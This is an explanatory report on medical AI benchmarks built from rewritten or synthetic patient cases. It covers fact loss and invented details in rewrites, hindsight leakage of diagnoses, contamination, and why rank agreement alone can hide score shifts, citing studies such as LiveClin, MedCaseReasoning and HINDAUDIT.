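# Medical AI benchmarks built from synthetic or rewritten cases: checking their difficulty, style effects, contamination and fit to real patients

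## How medical test cases are made and why they are rewritten

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. Many of the items are vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient followed by a question about, for example, the diagnosis or the next treatment. A model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the usual margin for chance error is about 2√(p(1−p)/n), so a score of 90% on 1,273 questions has a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025), a review of 39 such benchmarks, attributes their popularity to their low cost, their repeatability and doctors' familiarity with standardised exams.

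Language models now write many medical test items as well as answer them. In some benchmarks, a model called the rewriter turns a source case, which is an exam question, case report or hospital record, into a rewritten case. In others, a model makes up a synthetic case, which is not based on any one real patient. A score on a rewritten or synthetic case may not mean the same thing as a score on an original case.

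### Exam questions, case reports and hospital records

Licensing exams are the oldest of the three usual sources of test cases. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. One question describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, along with his sexual history, diabetes, vital signs and urine results, and offers four possible causes. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. In 2020 the best system answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

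That test now barely separates the best models. On Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), an evaluation company's archived leaderboard, the top three models all score about 96.4% and are within 0.15 points of each other, a gap of two questions on a test set of 1,273. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports accuracies of 92% to 99% for four newer systems. Small models still have some room to improve. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models of very different sizes and got scores from 67.5% to 94.7%.

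Exam vignettes also differ from practice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) points out that every licensing question contains all the information needed to answer it, while a clinician has to gather that information.

Case reports are journal articles in which doctors describe a single patient. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them because they include detailed test results, experts have reviewed the diagnoses, and the journals have removed the patients' identities. But doctors write up the patients who surprised them, so rare diseases and unusual presentations are overrepresented. The doctors also know the diagnosis when they write. Hindsight leakage occurs when information they recorded or selected only because they knew the diagnosis gives a model help that a doctor at the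 bedside would not have had.

Hospital records come closest to everyday care. They include notes, laboratory values and discharge summaries. A doctor writes the discharge summary at the end of a stay to sum it up and name the final diagnosis, so it has the hindsight problem too. *MTDiag* (2026) combines emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, with 392 case reports and a pool of 1.3 million invented patients, on the grounds that each source covers a different range of diseases.

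Most evaluations use no real patient data. The newest count, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real-world patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials. An earlier review of 519 studies, summarised in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found that 5% used real patient care data. The two reviews covered different sets of studies, so the rise from 5% to 23% is at best a rough sign that practice has improved.

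### Four ways to rewrite a case

Take an invented source case, written as a doctor might write it:

*A 52-year-old man came to the emergency department with pain and swelling of the right big toe, which had woken him at 3 a.m. He takes hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. His temperature was 37.6 °C. Fluid from the joint contained needle-shaped crystals and no bacteria. We diagnosed gout.*

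A rewriter can do four things with it, in rising order of distance from the original.

| Operation | What the rewriter does | The man with the painful toe |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording and keeps the facts | "A man of 52 seeks emergency care after a swollen, painful right great toe wakes him at 3 a.m. His only medicine is hydrochlorothiazide, for hypertension." The remaining findings follow in new words. |
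| Change of format | Turns a report into a question, or a text into a conversation | "What is the most likely diagnosis?" replaces the last sentence, with gout, septic arthritis, pseudogout and cellulitis as options. In a conversation, the tested model starts with the sore toe and learns of the crystals only if it orders a joint-fluid test. |
| Change of voice | Retells the case as another person would | "My big toe woke me at three in the morning and I can't stand the sheet touching it. I'm 52 and I take a water pill for my blood pressure." |
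| Full invention | Writes a new patient from a diagnosis or a topic | "A 58-year-old man with obesity develops sudden, severe pain at the base of his big toe after a dinner of steak and beer." |

Even the paraphrase adds a fact, because the word "only" rules out other medicines, which the source never mentions. The patient's own version is harder because it omits the crystals that confirm the diagnosis, but easier because it adds the unbearable bedsheet, a complaint that doctors associate with gout. The invented man is a textbook patient in every detail.

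Benchmarks usually combine these operations. For *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) stayed close to the original case reports. They used a model to delete the diagnosis and everything after it from 3,562 reports, then built wrong options from similarly worded entries in a standard list of diagnoses. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the reports more in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. They used GPT-4o to sort each report into fixed fields such as chief complaint and family history, and in one of their tests a second model supplies examination results when the tested model requests them. A model that plays the patient or supplies test results is called a simulator.

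People and ordinary software invent patients too. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) starts from patients that the program Synthea generated and staff then acted out in an electronic record system. According to the paper, this process can make the data too uniform and too clean, with gaps that follow simpler patterns than those in real patient records.

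Each way of making cases has a weakness as a sample of patients. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* observes that experts write good vignettes but few of them. Sampling real cases gives more breadth, but a random sample can miss rare emergencies and fill up with near-identical common complaints. The paper also discusses earlier studies that used model-written vignettes, none of which tried to match the whole patient population.

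### Why builders rewrite

Privacy is the main obstacle to using hospital records. Protected health information generally cannot leave an institution's control, as Nananukul and Kejriwal note, so it is hard to publish a test set of real records or even send one to a commercial model. Private data also blocks replication. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) built *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 benchmarks, entirely from open data, partly because the best-known broad alternative, MedHELM, relies largely on proprietary datasets that outsiders cannot obtain. A rewritten case can be shared if the rewriter has removed everything that could identify the patient.

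To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled MedQA's answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question. On a five-option question, the deletion raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, making the test slightly easier than the exam.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. MedQA's questions were all freely available online before the benchmark existed, so a model may have been trained on them many times. Benchmark builders respond by rewording old items or using material too recent to be in the training data. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues used only case reports published after July 2024.

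Some builders want to test behaviour that an exam question cannot elicit, such as whether a model asks about a symptom without being prompted. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 patient cases. A simulator plays each patient, and the tested model has up to 32 turns to ask questions and order examinations.

Then there is money, and here LiveClin has unusually detailed accounts.

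### LiveClin, from case report to exam

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark whose questions they plan to replace every January and July with new ones from the previous six months' case reports. For the first edition, they sampled 2,150 reports from the first half of 2025 across 72 disease groups.

OpenAI's model o3 rewrote the reports, acting as both generator and critic. As generator, it turned each report into an opening scene limited to what a doctor would know when the patient arrived, followed by three to six questions with ten options each. Every question adds new findings, so a case runs from first assessment through diagnosis to later treatment. As critic, o3 checked the set for clinical accuracy and complexity and sent it back with comments, for up to ten rounds. This left 2,092 sets. As judge, o3 then compared each set with its source report, checked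 that a reader could deduce the answers from the visible information, and cut the number to 1,869.

Doctors became involved only at the review stage, when 239 licensed physicians checked the sets, with senior physicians inspecting the first reviewers' work. They passed 1,822 sets and rejected 47 (2.5%). The final benchmark has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

The physicians' review took 1,772 hours and cost about $42,000. Writing the questions cost much less. In a side experiment on 200 reports, Wang and colleagues had physicians write questions at about $4,500 per 100 reports, compared with $222 for the generator and critic. Reviewing physicians accepted nearly the same share of each, 92.5% of the physicians' questions and 93.0% of the generated ones. But the generated questions were much more difficult, where difficulty means how often a stated group of models or people answers an item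 wrongly. Three older, mostly small models were all correct on 38.5% of the physicians' questions and only 5.5% of the generated ones.

The team traced over 80% of that shift to clinically relevant causes such as incomplete information and more plausible wrong options. That seems believable, but up to a fifth of the shift has some other cause, and the definition of "difficult" here is based on three models.

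Wang and colleagues tested 26 models, most from 2025 or earlier, and the best got 35.7% of cases right. On a sample of 100 cases, chief physicians did better than every model, while o3 and GPT-5 narrowly beat attending physicians. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases published before its knowledge cutoff and nearly ten points lower on later ones. It may have seen the earlier cases in training, or its medical knowledge may have been out of date for the later ones, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

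### Three questions, and why a correct ranking is not enough

LiveClin's results raise three questions that apply to any benchmark made this way. The first is whether the rewritten case is as hard as its source. Researchers can test this directly with a paired comparison, giving the same model both versions and comparing the results item by item. The second is whether models benefit from the style of the text. A style artefact is a regular feature of how the text was produced that is unrelated to the patient but helps a model find the answer. A related worry is self-bias, the extra score a model gets on items it generated itself. In LiveClin, o3 wrote the questions and also finished in the top two, which doesn't prove self-bias but is worth checking. The third question is whether the scores carry over to real patients. Any difference between the benchmark's cases and those a model would encounter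 in use is called a distribution shift.

Builders often answer such doubts by showing that their benchmark ranks models in the expected order. *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes two common measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark and a reference benchmark put in the same order. Spearman correlation compares the two full rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. *EvalBuilder* also notes that a benchmark can rank models perfectly while shifting all their scores or squeezing them together.

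Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the source cases, and rewriting turns every score r into 15 + 0.5r. The new scores are 60%, 55% and 50%. They correlate perfectly with the old scores and rank the models in the same order. But a hospital that requires 75% would have accepted two of the models on the source cases and would now reject all three, and the gap between the best and worst models has halved. Rank agreement doesn't detect a change that affects all models alike, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

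Shifts of this size are common in practice. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options from exam questions and had a judge model grade free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The scoring rule can affect results as much as the cases do. In Fang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of encounters but passed only 29.4% once it also had to ask every required question and complete every required action. LiveClin's 35.7% is the share of cases in which the model answered every question correctly, with an average of 4.69 questions per case. If errors were independent, a model that answered about 80% of single questions correctly would get a similar score (0.80 to the power 4.69 is 0.35).

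Bang reports scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based tests. The tests differ in both their cases and their scoring, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to weaker clinical skill.

The ranking of models can also change with the question format. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on how urgently a patient needs care, first with four fixed answers and then in free conversation about the same cases. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in the fixed format with 85.3%, but sixth in conversation with 71.9%.

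## Checking that a rewritten case keeps the facts of its source

Comparing scores on a source case and its rewritten version only makes sense if both describe the same patient. If the rewriter dropped a laboratory result or made up a symptom, the score may change because of that error rather than the new wording, so the facts need to be checked first.

### Counting facts in both directions

Start by splitting the source case into single facts, each small enough to be true or false by itself. Look for each one in the rewritten case and mark it as kept, lost or altered. Then go the other way: split the rewritten case into facts and list the ones that have no counterpart in the source. This gives two rates:

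- Recall of facts = facts kept ÷ facts in the source case
- Rate of additions = facts added ÷ facts in the rewritten case

Take the man with the painful toe again, and suppose a rewriter produces this version:

*A 52-year-old man with hypertension presents to the emergency department with pain and swelling of the left big toe, which woke him at 3 a.m. He had a similar attack last year, drinks beer most evenings and has no known drug allergies. His temperature is 37.6 °C. Joint fluid shows needle-shaped crystals.*

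The source has twelve facts, not counting the diagnosis, which the rewriter should remove because it is the answer. The rewritten case has thirteen.

| Mark | Facts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Age 52; male; came to the emergency department; toe pain; toe swelling; woke at 3 a.m.; high blood pressure; 37.6 °C; needle-shaped crystals | 9 |
| Lost | Takes hydrochlorothiazide; no bacteria in the joint fluid | 2 |
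| Altered | The right toe became the left toe | 1 |
| Added | Similar attack last year; beer most evenings; no known drug allergies | 3 |

Recall is 9/12, or 75%, and the rate of additions is 3/13, or 23%. Both figures depend on how finely the checker splits the text into facts. Counting "pain and swelling" as one fact gives a recall of 8/11, or 73%, so a builder should split every case by the same rule.

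The rates also count all facts equally, though some matter more than others. Moving the pain to the other foot doesn't affect the diagnosis, but losing "no bacteria" means a doctor would have to consider an infected joint. The beer and the earlier attack both point towards gout and make the case easier. It helps to mark which changes could affect the answer.

Many checks only test whether the source's facts appear in the rewrite. A rewrite that keeps all twelve facts of its source and invents twelve more has 100% recall, although half of its facts are invented. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) found a similar problem when a model retold 1,000 MedQA questions in three voices, one clinical and two in which the patient speaks. A separate model listed the facts of each original and checked that they all appeared in the retelling. The team regenerated any retellings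 that failed, so all 3,000 passed. Three model judges then looked for additions. Depending on the judge, 79% to 94% of the patients' versions contained at least one new detail that could change the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy or an exposure. The clinical versions had fewer, but the judges disagreed more about them, with results from 23% to 61%. Models also invented details when they turned the patients' accounts back into clinical prose.

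A check that looks only for added facts misses omitted ones. It would pass a rewrite that said only "a man has a sore toe" and left out the rest of the case.

Comparing a rewritten case with its source can reveal additions that a check for medical errors would miss, because information can be medically correct and still be absent from the source. In *What's Going On With Me*, researchers used GPT-4, now an old model, to rewrite hospital discharge letters for patients. Of 860 sentences, 207 (24.1%) contained medical information that GPT-4 had added, but reviewers found only 31 sentences medically incorrect.

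When test questions are rewritten, their answers also need checking. The rubric in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) has separate items for whether a rewrite kept the meaning, whether it added facts, and whether a correct answer stayed correct and a wrong one stayed wrong. The last item guards against a rewriter correcting a wrong answer and leaving the question with two right ones.

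Early chatbots both dropped and added facts when they rewrote cases. In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT rewrite children's cases for readers with different levels of health literacy. It dropped the more complex symptoms from 87.5% of the cases when writing for readers with low health literacy, and added a diagnosis to 80% of the cases when writing for readers with high health literacy.

### What 4.6 million rephrased notes lost

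Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) ran the largest test of rephrasing in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) paraphrase 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC hospital databases in "high-quality" clinical English. Each model did this twice, once with whole notes and once with chunks of about 150 words.

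Millions of notes are too many to compare fact by fact, so the team tested whether the rephrased notes were still useful for a task. They trained a classifier on original notes and tested it on other originals, then trained and tested the same kind of classifier on rephrased notes. If rephrasing had removed information the task needs, the second classifier should do worse.

It did about as well on three of the four tasks: predicting death in hospital, predicting readmission within 30 days, and assigning each stay to one of 369 billing groups. Accuracy on billing groups fell slightly with two of the three rewriters. The originals' accuracy had a 95% interval of 30.8% to 32.1%. Qwen's versions scored 29.9% with whole notes and 29.3% with chunks, while Llama's scored 30.6% and 30.5%, just below the interval.

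The fourth task was diagnosis coding, in which the classifier picks all the codes that apply to a patient from a list of nearly 8,000. The measure was micro F1, which pools the code assignments of all patients and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the classifier assigned). With the original notes, the classifier scored 0.564.

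| Rewriter | Whole notes | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.458 | 0.539 |
| Mistral | 0.522 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.452 | 0.519 |

Liu and colleagues describe the whole-note loss as 4 to 10% in micro F1, meaning points on the F1 scale. The exact scores show a loss of 4.2 to 11.2 points, or 7% to 20% of the original score.

This pattern makes sense because many parts of a note reflect a patient's risk of dying, so a paraphrase can lose several details and still convey that the patient is very ill. A diagnosis code, however, may depend on one phrase. Most benchmark questions probably resemble the coding task, because the right answer often depends on a single finding.

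Rephrasing notes in chunks lost fewer facts than rephrasing them whole, because the models had trouble carrying detail through a long text. Gemini 2.5 models split 25 original notes and their rephrased versions into facts and checked each set against the other. For the five notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama kept 31% of the facts when it rephrased the whole note and 79% when it worked in chunks. Mistral kept 72% and 78%, respectively.

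But working in chunks also produced more false statements. The share of Llama's statements that the original note supported fell from 90% to 87%, and Mistral's fell from 96% to 94%. A model that processes only one chunk has no access to the rest of the note, and it sometimes fills the gap with plausible details. Five notes are too few to establish the size of this trade-off.

One of the authors also read samples of the errors. Most came from misreading the context. One rephrased note gives a respiration rate of 142 per minute, but 142 was the patient's blood pressure. Another lists a current smoker as a former smoker. A third describes iron treatment for anaemia, when the original mentions only an iron test. A doctor reading only the rephrased note might catch the first error but would have no reason to doubt the other two.

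The models used for rewriting were small and are now old, and larger ones may lose less of the source's information. Two other open models of that period, Gemma 2 and Mixtral, gave similar results, but the study did not test any frontier model.

### MedCaseReasoning's filters and its physician review

Benchmark builders usually work with fewer texts and stronger models, and they can discard bad cases. To build *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the doctors had discussed alternative diagnoses.

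OpenAI's o4-mini then turned each report into a case presentation, a list of the doctors' reasons and a final diagnosis. The team instructed it to use only facts from the report, not to "smooth out" missing data, and to end the presentation before the text revealed the diagnosis. In a parallel step, o4-mini graded the reports, and the team dropped those with no stated diagnosis, fewer than two plausible alternatives or large gaps in the patient's history, leaving 19,428 reports.

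For the last filter, the team used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that it would not miss the same errors as the model that wrote the drafts. Gemini compared each draft with its source report using a checklist. Every fact had to be traceable to the report, the presentation could contain only what the doctors knew before they had a working list of diagnoses, and there had to be enough information to reach the right diagnosis. The team removed any case that failed even one item. About a quarter failed, leaving 14,489, from which the team picked 897 for the test set.

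Four board-certified physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases. In 92%, the final diagnosis matched the source article and a reader could reasonably infer it from the presentation. In 93%, the reasoning steps were faithful to the source article and clinically relevant.

These are good results, particularly on invented details. But neither Gemini's checklist nor the physicians' questions covered which facts from the report were missing. A case could lose half of its negative findings and still pass, as long as the diagnosis could be inferred. The auditor that Singh and colleagues used had the opposite gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may still have missing or invented details, and that a few give away the diagnosis.

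If the 92% figure holds for the test set, about 70 of its 897 cases have a diagnosis that is unfaithful to the article or hard to infer from the text, which limits what a score can mean. The true number may be lower, because the team chose the test cases for their high reasoning scores.

### How too much feedback strips a case

Many pipelines have a model criticise a draft and revise it, as LiveClin's did for up to ten rounds. Each revision can lose facts. When Liu and colleagues had models rephrase their own output five times, performance on diagnosis coding kept falling, though performance on readmission prediction stayed steady.

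Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, encountered a related problem when building ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas that shows which ethical values a model favours. GPT-5.2 drafted each dilemma using a published case as inspiration, then graded the draft against four rubrics covering clinical plausibility, ethics, style and the balance between the two options. The early prompts presented its comments as required fixes and instructed the generator to "address all feedback". The generator rewrote the drafts aggressively, and the new versions satisfied every point of the rubrics but lost the specific, realistic details that had made the patients believable.

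The rubrics help explain this. One item rewards removing background details that don't affect the choice, another rewards concise text, and none rewards keeping a detail. The builders fixed the problem by making the feedback optional, stopping after one round, and telling the model to preserve the draft and make only minimal, targeted changes. They describe this as a lesson from development and give no before-and-after measurements.

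After the fix, physicians still rejected 60 of 110 candidates. They edited 48% of the remaining 50, changing a median of 42% of the words in the edited vignettes. When a rewrite has a source case, a sensible precaution is to list the facts of that case before the first revision and check them again after the last.

### Physicians and models as checkers

Models are cheap enough to check every case, but they are much better at detecting wrong facts than missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this on notes of doctor–patient consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error, and asked model judges to grade the notes against the transcript. Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, and in 50%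 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The same gap appeared when two of the versions were rerun on a model from another family.

Fox and colleagues suspected that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to examine. Changing the wording or taking several votes helped little. Listing the facts of the source and then checking each one, as described at the start of this section, did help. Even so, their best single prompt flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones. A slower, multi-step version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. Both did badly when a note stated a fact twice and the planted error removed only one of the two statements.

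Physicians don't seem to have this weakness, but they miss many omissions and factual errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a news summary from a medical reference service, describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians in that experiment caught a quarter to a third of the errors, for both omissions and factual errors. Someone hired to audit a benchmark would presumably read more carefully than these physicians, who were answering patient messages.

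A reviewer's experience may also affect whether they catch invented details. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 model-written drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the passage, and the least experienced one left it in.

Physicians also disagree about which omissions matter. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from model-written hospital summaries. At least one considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71. A benchmark builder who relies on one reviewer will therefore get only that reviewer's judgment of what is important.

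Perfect agreement is therefore hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues had three physicians rate 300 of their retellings, and the physicians flagged no omitted or altered facts in 900 ratings. If they would have noticed every error, zero flags in 300 retellings means that the true error rate is probably below about 1% (the usual upper limit for zero events is 3/n). If together they would have noticed only a third of the errors, the limit is about 3%. The ratings can't show which is closer, because both careful and careless reviewers could have flagged nothing. The ratings also don't measure added details, which the model judges found in most of the patients' versions. Singh and colleagues rightly call the result a screening check and do not treat it as evidence that the raters are reliable.

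A benchmark builder can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting known omissions and invented details in some of the cases and counting how many the reviewers flag. If a physician finds 18 of 20 planted errors and flags nothing else, the other cases are probably sound, but if the physician finds only 6, the absence of other flags is weak evidence that they are.

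## Finding answers that leak into the case text

A rewritten case can match every fact in its source and still be too easy, because the source's author already knew the diagnosis and may have let it leak into the text. Some forms of this hindsight leakage are much easier to find than others.

### Four kinds of leak

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to diagnose the man with the painful toe when he arrives, before any tests. A case text written after his treatment could give the answer away in four ways.

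| Kind of leak | Example | Why it is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Named diagnosis | "He will attend the gout clinic." | It states the answer. |
| Confirmatory test | "Joint fluid contained needle-shaped crystals." | Nobody had sampled the joint yet. |
| Treatment | "The pain settled on colchicine." | Doctors use this drug mainly for gout. |
| Selected details | The text mentions the 3 a.m. pain and the water pill but leaves out that he stubbed the toe the day before. | Every fact was available on arrival, but the writer kept the ones that fit gout. |

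Whether a clue counts as a leak depends on the stage of the case at which the question is set. Mentioning crystals in the joint fluid is a leak if the model has to make a first diagnosis, but not if it has to choose a treatment after the joint-fluid result has come back.

Even careful builders can miss confirmatory results in the case text. Some of MedCaseReasoning's presentations contain such results, or even the final diagnosis. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for having a model rewrite the presentations before training on them.

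Treatments and test orders can leak the answer even when they are dated correctly. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model as its main example. This software uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC is the probability that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to 0.47 when predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded. The software seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors were already worried.

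Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop to the doctors' judgment, because excluding the later predictions also changes the mix of patients. A newer version of the software lost only about 0.02 in a similar test. The distinction still matters for benchmarks, because a sentence such as "The team ordered a joint-fluid test" may be true and correctly dated, but it reveals to the model what the team suspected.

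Answers that leak through the choice of details are the hardest to find, because each detail is true and was available at the time. An experiment in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) gives an idea of how much this selection can raise accuracy. GPT-5.5 diagnosed 181 cases in two ways. In the first, it requested information step by step, without knowing what the results would be. In the second, it read the complete case with the diagnosis withheld and picked the most useful facts, then a fresh run of the model made a diagnosis from those facts alone. With three requests, the model obtained 2.09 new facts on average and diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly. With the same number of facts chosen after reading the full case, it diagnosed 63.0% correctly.

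The experiment covers only cases the model could solve from the complete text, and it doesn't measure leakage in any existing benchmark. But both sets of facts were true of the same patients, so a writer who knows how a case ended can make it far easier to solve without adding anything false.

### HINDAUDIT's four versions of each patient

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) describe HINDAUDIT, the most thorough measurement of hindsight in hospital text, in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They started with 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering the 50 most common diagnosis groups. They left out injuries, mental disorders and patients whose doctors probably knew the diagnosis before arrival, such as transfers from other hospitals.

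The main comparison used 1,053 of these admissions, each in four versions. For the benchmark-style summary, the team copied the method of DiagGym, a simulated hospital for training diagnostic models, introduced in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025). A 14-billion-parameter model read the hospital record and summarised the patient's state before arrival. The team instructed it to leave out test results, treatments and any hint of a diagnosis. They then applied DiagGym's filter, which rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis.

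The version closest to actual patient care is reconstructed from triage records. A triage nurse writes these records when the patient arrives, to decide how urgently the patient needs care.

Four models read one version at a time and ranked the 50 groups of diagnoses. The table shows how often their top-ranked group was correct, averaged over the models. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

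| Version | What it contains | Main test | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge history | The part of the discharge summary before the physical examination | 45.3% | 43.1% |
| Benchmark-style summary | The model-written account of the patient before arrival | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| Triage reconstruction | Sex, complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency at triage, plus allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 25.0% |
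| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 23.5% |

The benchmark-style summary raised accuracy by 14.2 points over the triage reconstruction (95% interval 12.0 to 16.5), and the discharge history raised it by 19.8 points (17.5 to 22.2). Both gaps appeared in all four models and were largest in a fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, which the team added later.

Zhu and colleagues found these gaps while exploring the data, after their planned tests came out negative. Because such exploration can turn up chance patterns, they repeated the comparison on 1,091 admissions of other patients. They decided in advance that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. This replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't show that other hospitals' records would behave the same way, because the new patients came from the same hospital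 and their records went through the same processing.

The summary helped more with some diagnoses than others. It added 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery and 27 for bleeding in the gut. It made the models slightly worse on nausea and vomiting, headache and non-specific chest pain. In those groups the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis, so extra text can only distract. Each group had 10 to 31 cases, so the individual figures are rough.

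### Why names and style don't explain the gap

Among a larger set of summaries that passed the filter, 46.9% still contained a word from the name of the diagnosis. To test whether such words explained the gaps in accuracy, Zhu and colleagues deleted them from all four versions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points in every version, so the words had helped the models about equally in each. The gaps remained at 14.8 points for the summary and 20.3 for the discharge history.

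Style could also explain why models score higher on the summaries. The summaries are fluent prose of the kind that language models produce, which models might read more easily than the triage reconstruction's list of fields. To test this, the team gave the reconstruction to the model that had written the summaries and had it write a narrative under the same instructions. Across five models, this raised accuracy by only 1.5 points and left the original summaries 13.2 points ahead. The comparison slightly favoured the narratives, because they named a diagnosis in 531 of 1,635 cases, up from 450 in the lists of fields.

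So most of the difference comes from what the summaries contain. But the control doesn't separate the effect of how much information the summaries contain from the effect of which information was selected, because the narratives were based on less information.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect than either control. With a different prompt, one model's gap shrank from 14.9 to 10.0 points for the summary and from 20.7 to 7.1 for the discharge history. The direction of the result seems solid, but its exact size depends on the prompt.

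To find the words responsible, the team trained a simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs. It identified the right group for 49.1% of the summaries. Deleting the names of diagnoses changed this by less than a percentage point, and so did deleting words about tests, treatments, the hospital stay or the patient's history. With all of these deleted, the classifier still scored 49.9%, about 14 points more than from the complaint alone. It relied most on descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools caused by digested blood) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for intestinal obstruction.

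### Why the gap is an upper bound

A clinician would have learned of some of those symptoms at the bedside anyway. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an invented 68-year-old woman. Her triage record lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of hypertension and arthritis. The summary of the same visit mentions two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary doesn't mention a bleed, but the stools and the ibuprofen make one the obvious answer.

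The text doesn't show whether a doctor could have learned all of this by asking her a few questions, or whether she mentioned the stools in passing among a dozen other complaints and the doctor who wrote the discharge summary kept that detail because the bleed was by then known. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote during the visit, so the triage reconstruction lacks the patient's own account of the illness. The gap therefore combines the effects of hindsight and ordinary history-taking, and hindsight could explain at most 14.2 points in this comparison.

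The true share could be much smaller. The triage reconstruction scored only 0.2 points more than sex and complaint alone, which suggests that a doctor with that record and no conversation would have little to go on. Only notes written at admission, before anyone knew the diagnosis, could separate the two effects.

The past illnesses in the reconstruction also come from the discharge summary, so the baseline may contain some hindsight too, which would cause an error in the other direction. This error is probably small, because the past illnesses added almost nothing to accuracy.

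Another limit is that the team tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all several generations old, because it kept the records on its own server. A frontier model might gain less from the summaries because it makes better use of a short triage record, or gain more because it detects subtler clues.

The team also tested six models as agents, which read one version of the case, ordered up to eight real examinations and then named a diagnosis. Being able to order tests narrowed the gaps to 7.2 points for the summary and 12.5 for the discharge history. The summary gap was 8.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 8.6 for the 14-billion one and 5.9 for the largest, which had 72 billion, so there was no clear trend with model size.

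Switching from the summary to the triage reconstruction barely changed the order of the six agents, reversing just one of the 15 pairs. Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs, is then (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The scores still shifted, with the best agent getting 44.6% from the summaries, about 6 points more than from the triage reconstruction. The agents were quite far apart in ability, and nobody has checked whether text that leaks the answer can reorder models that are nearly tied.

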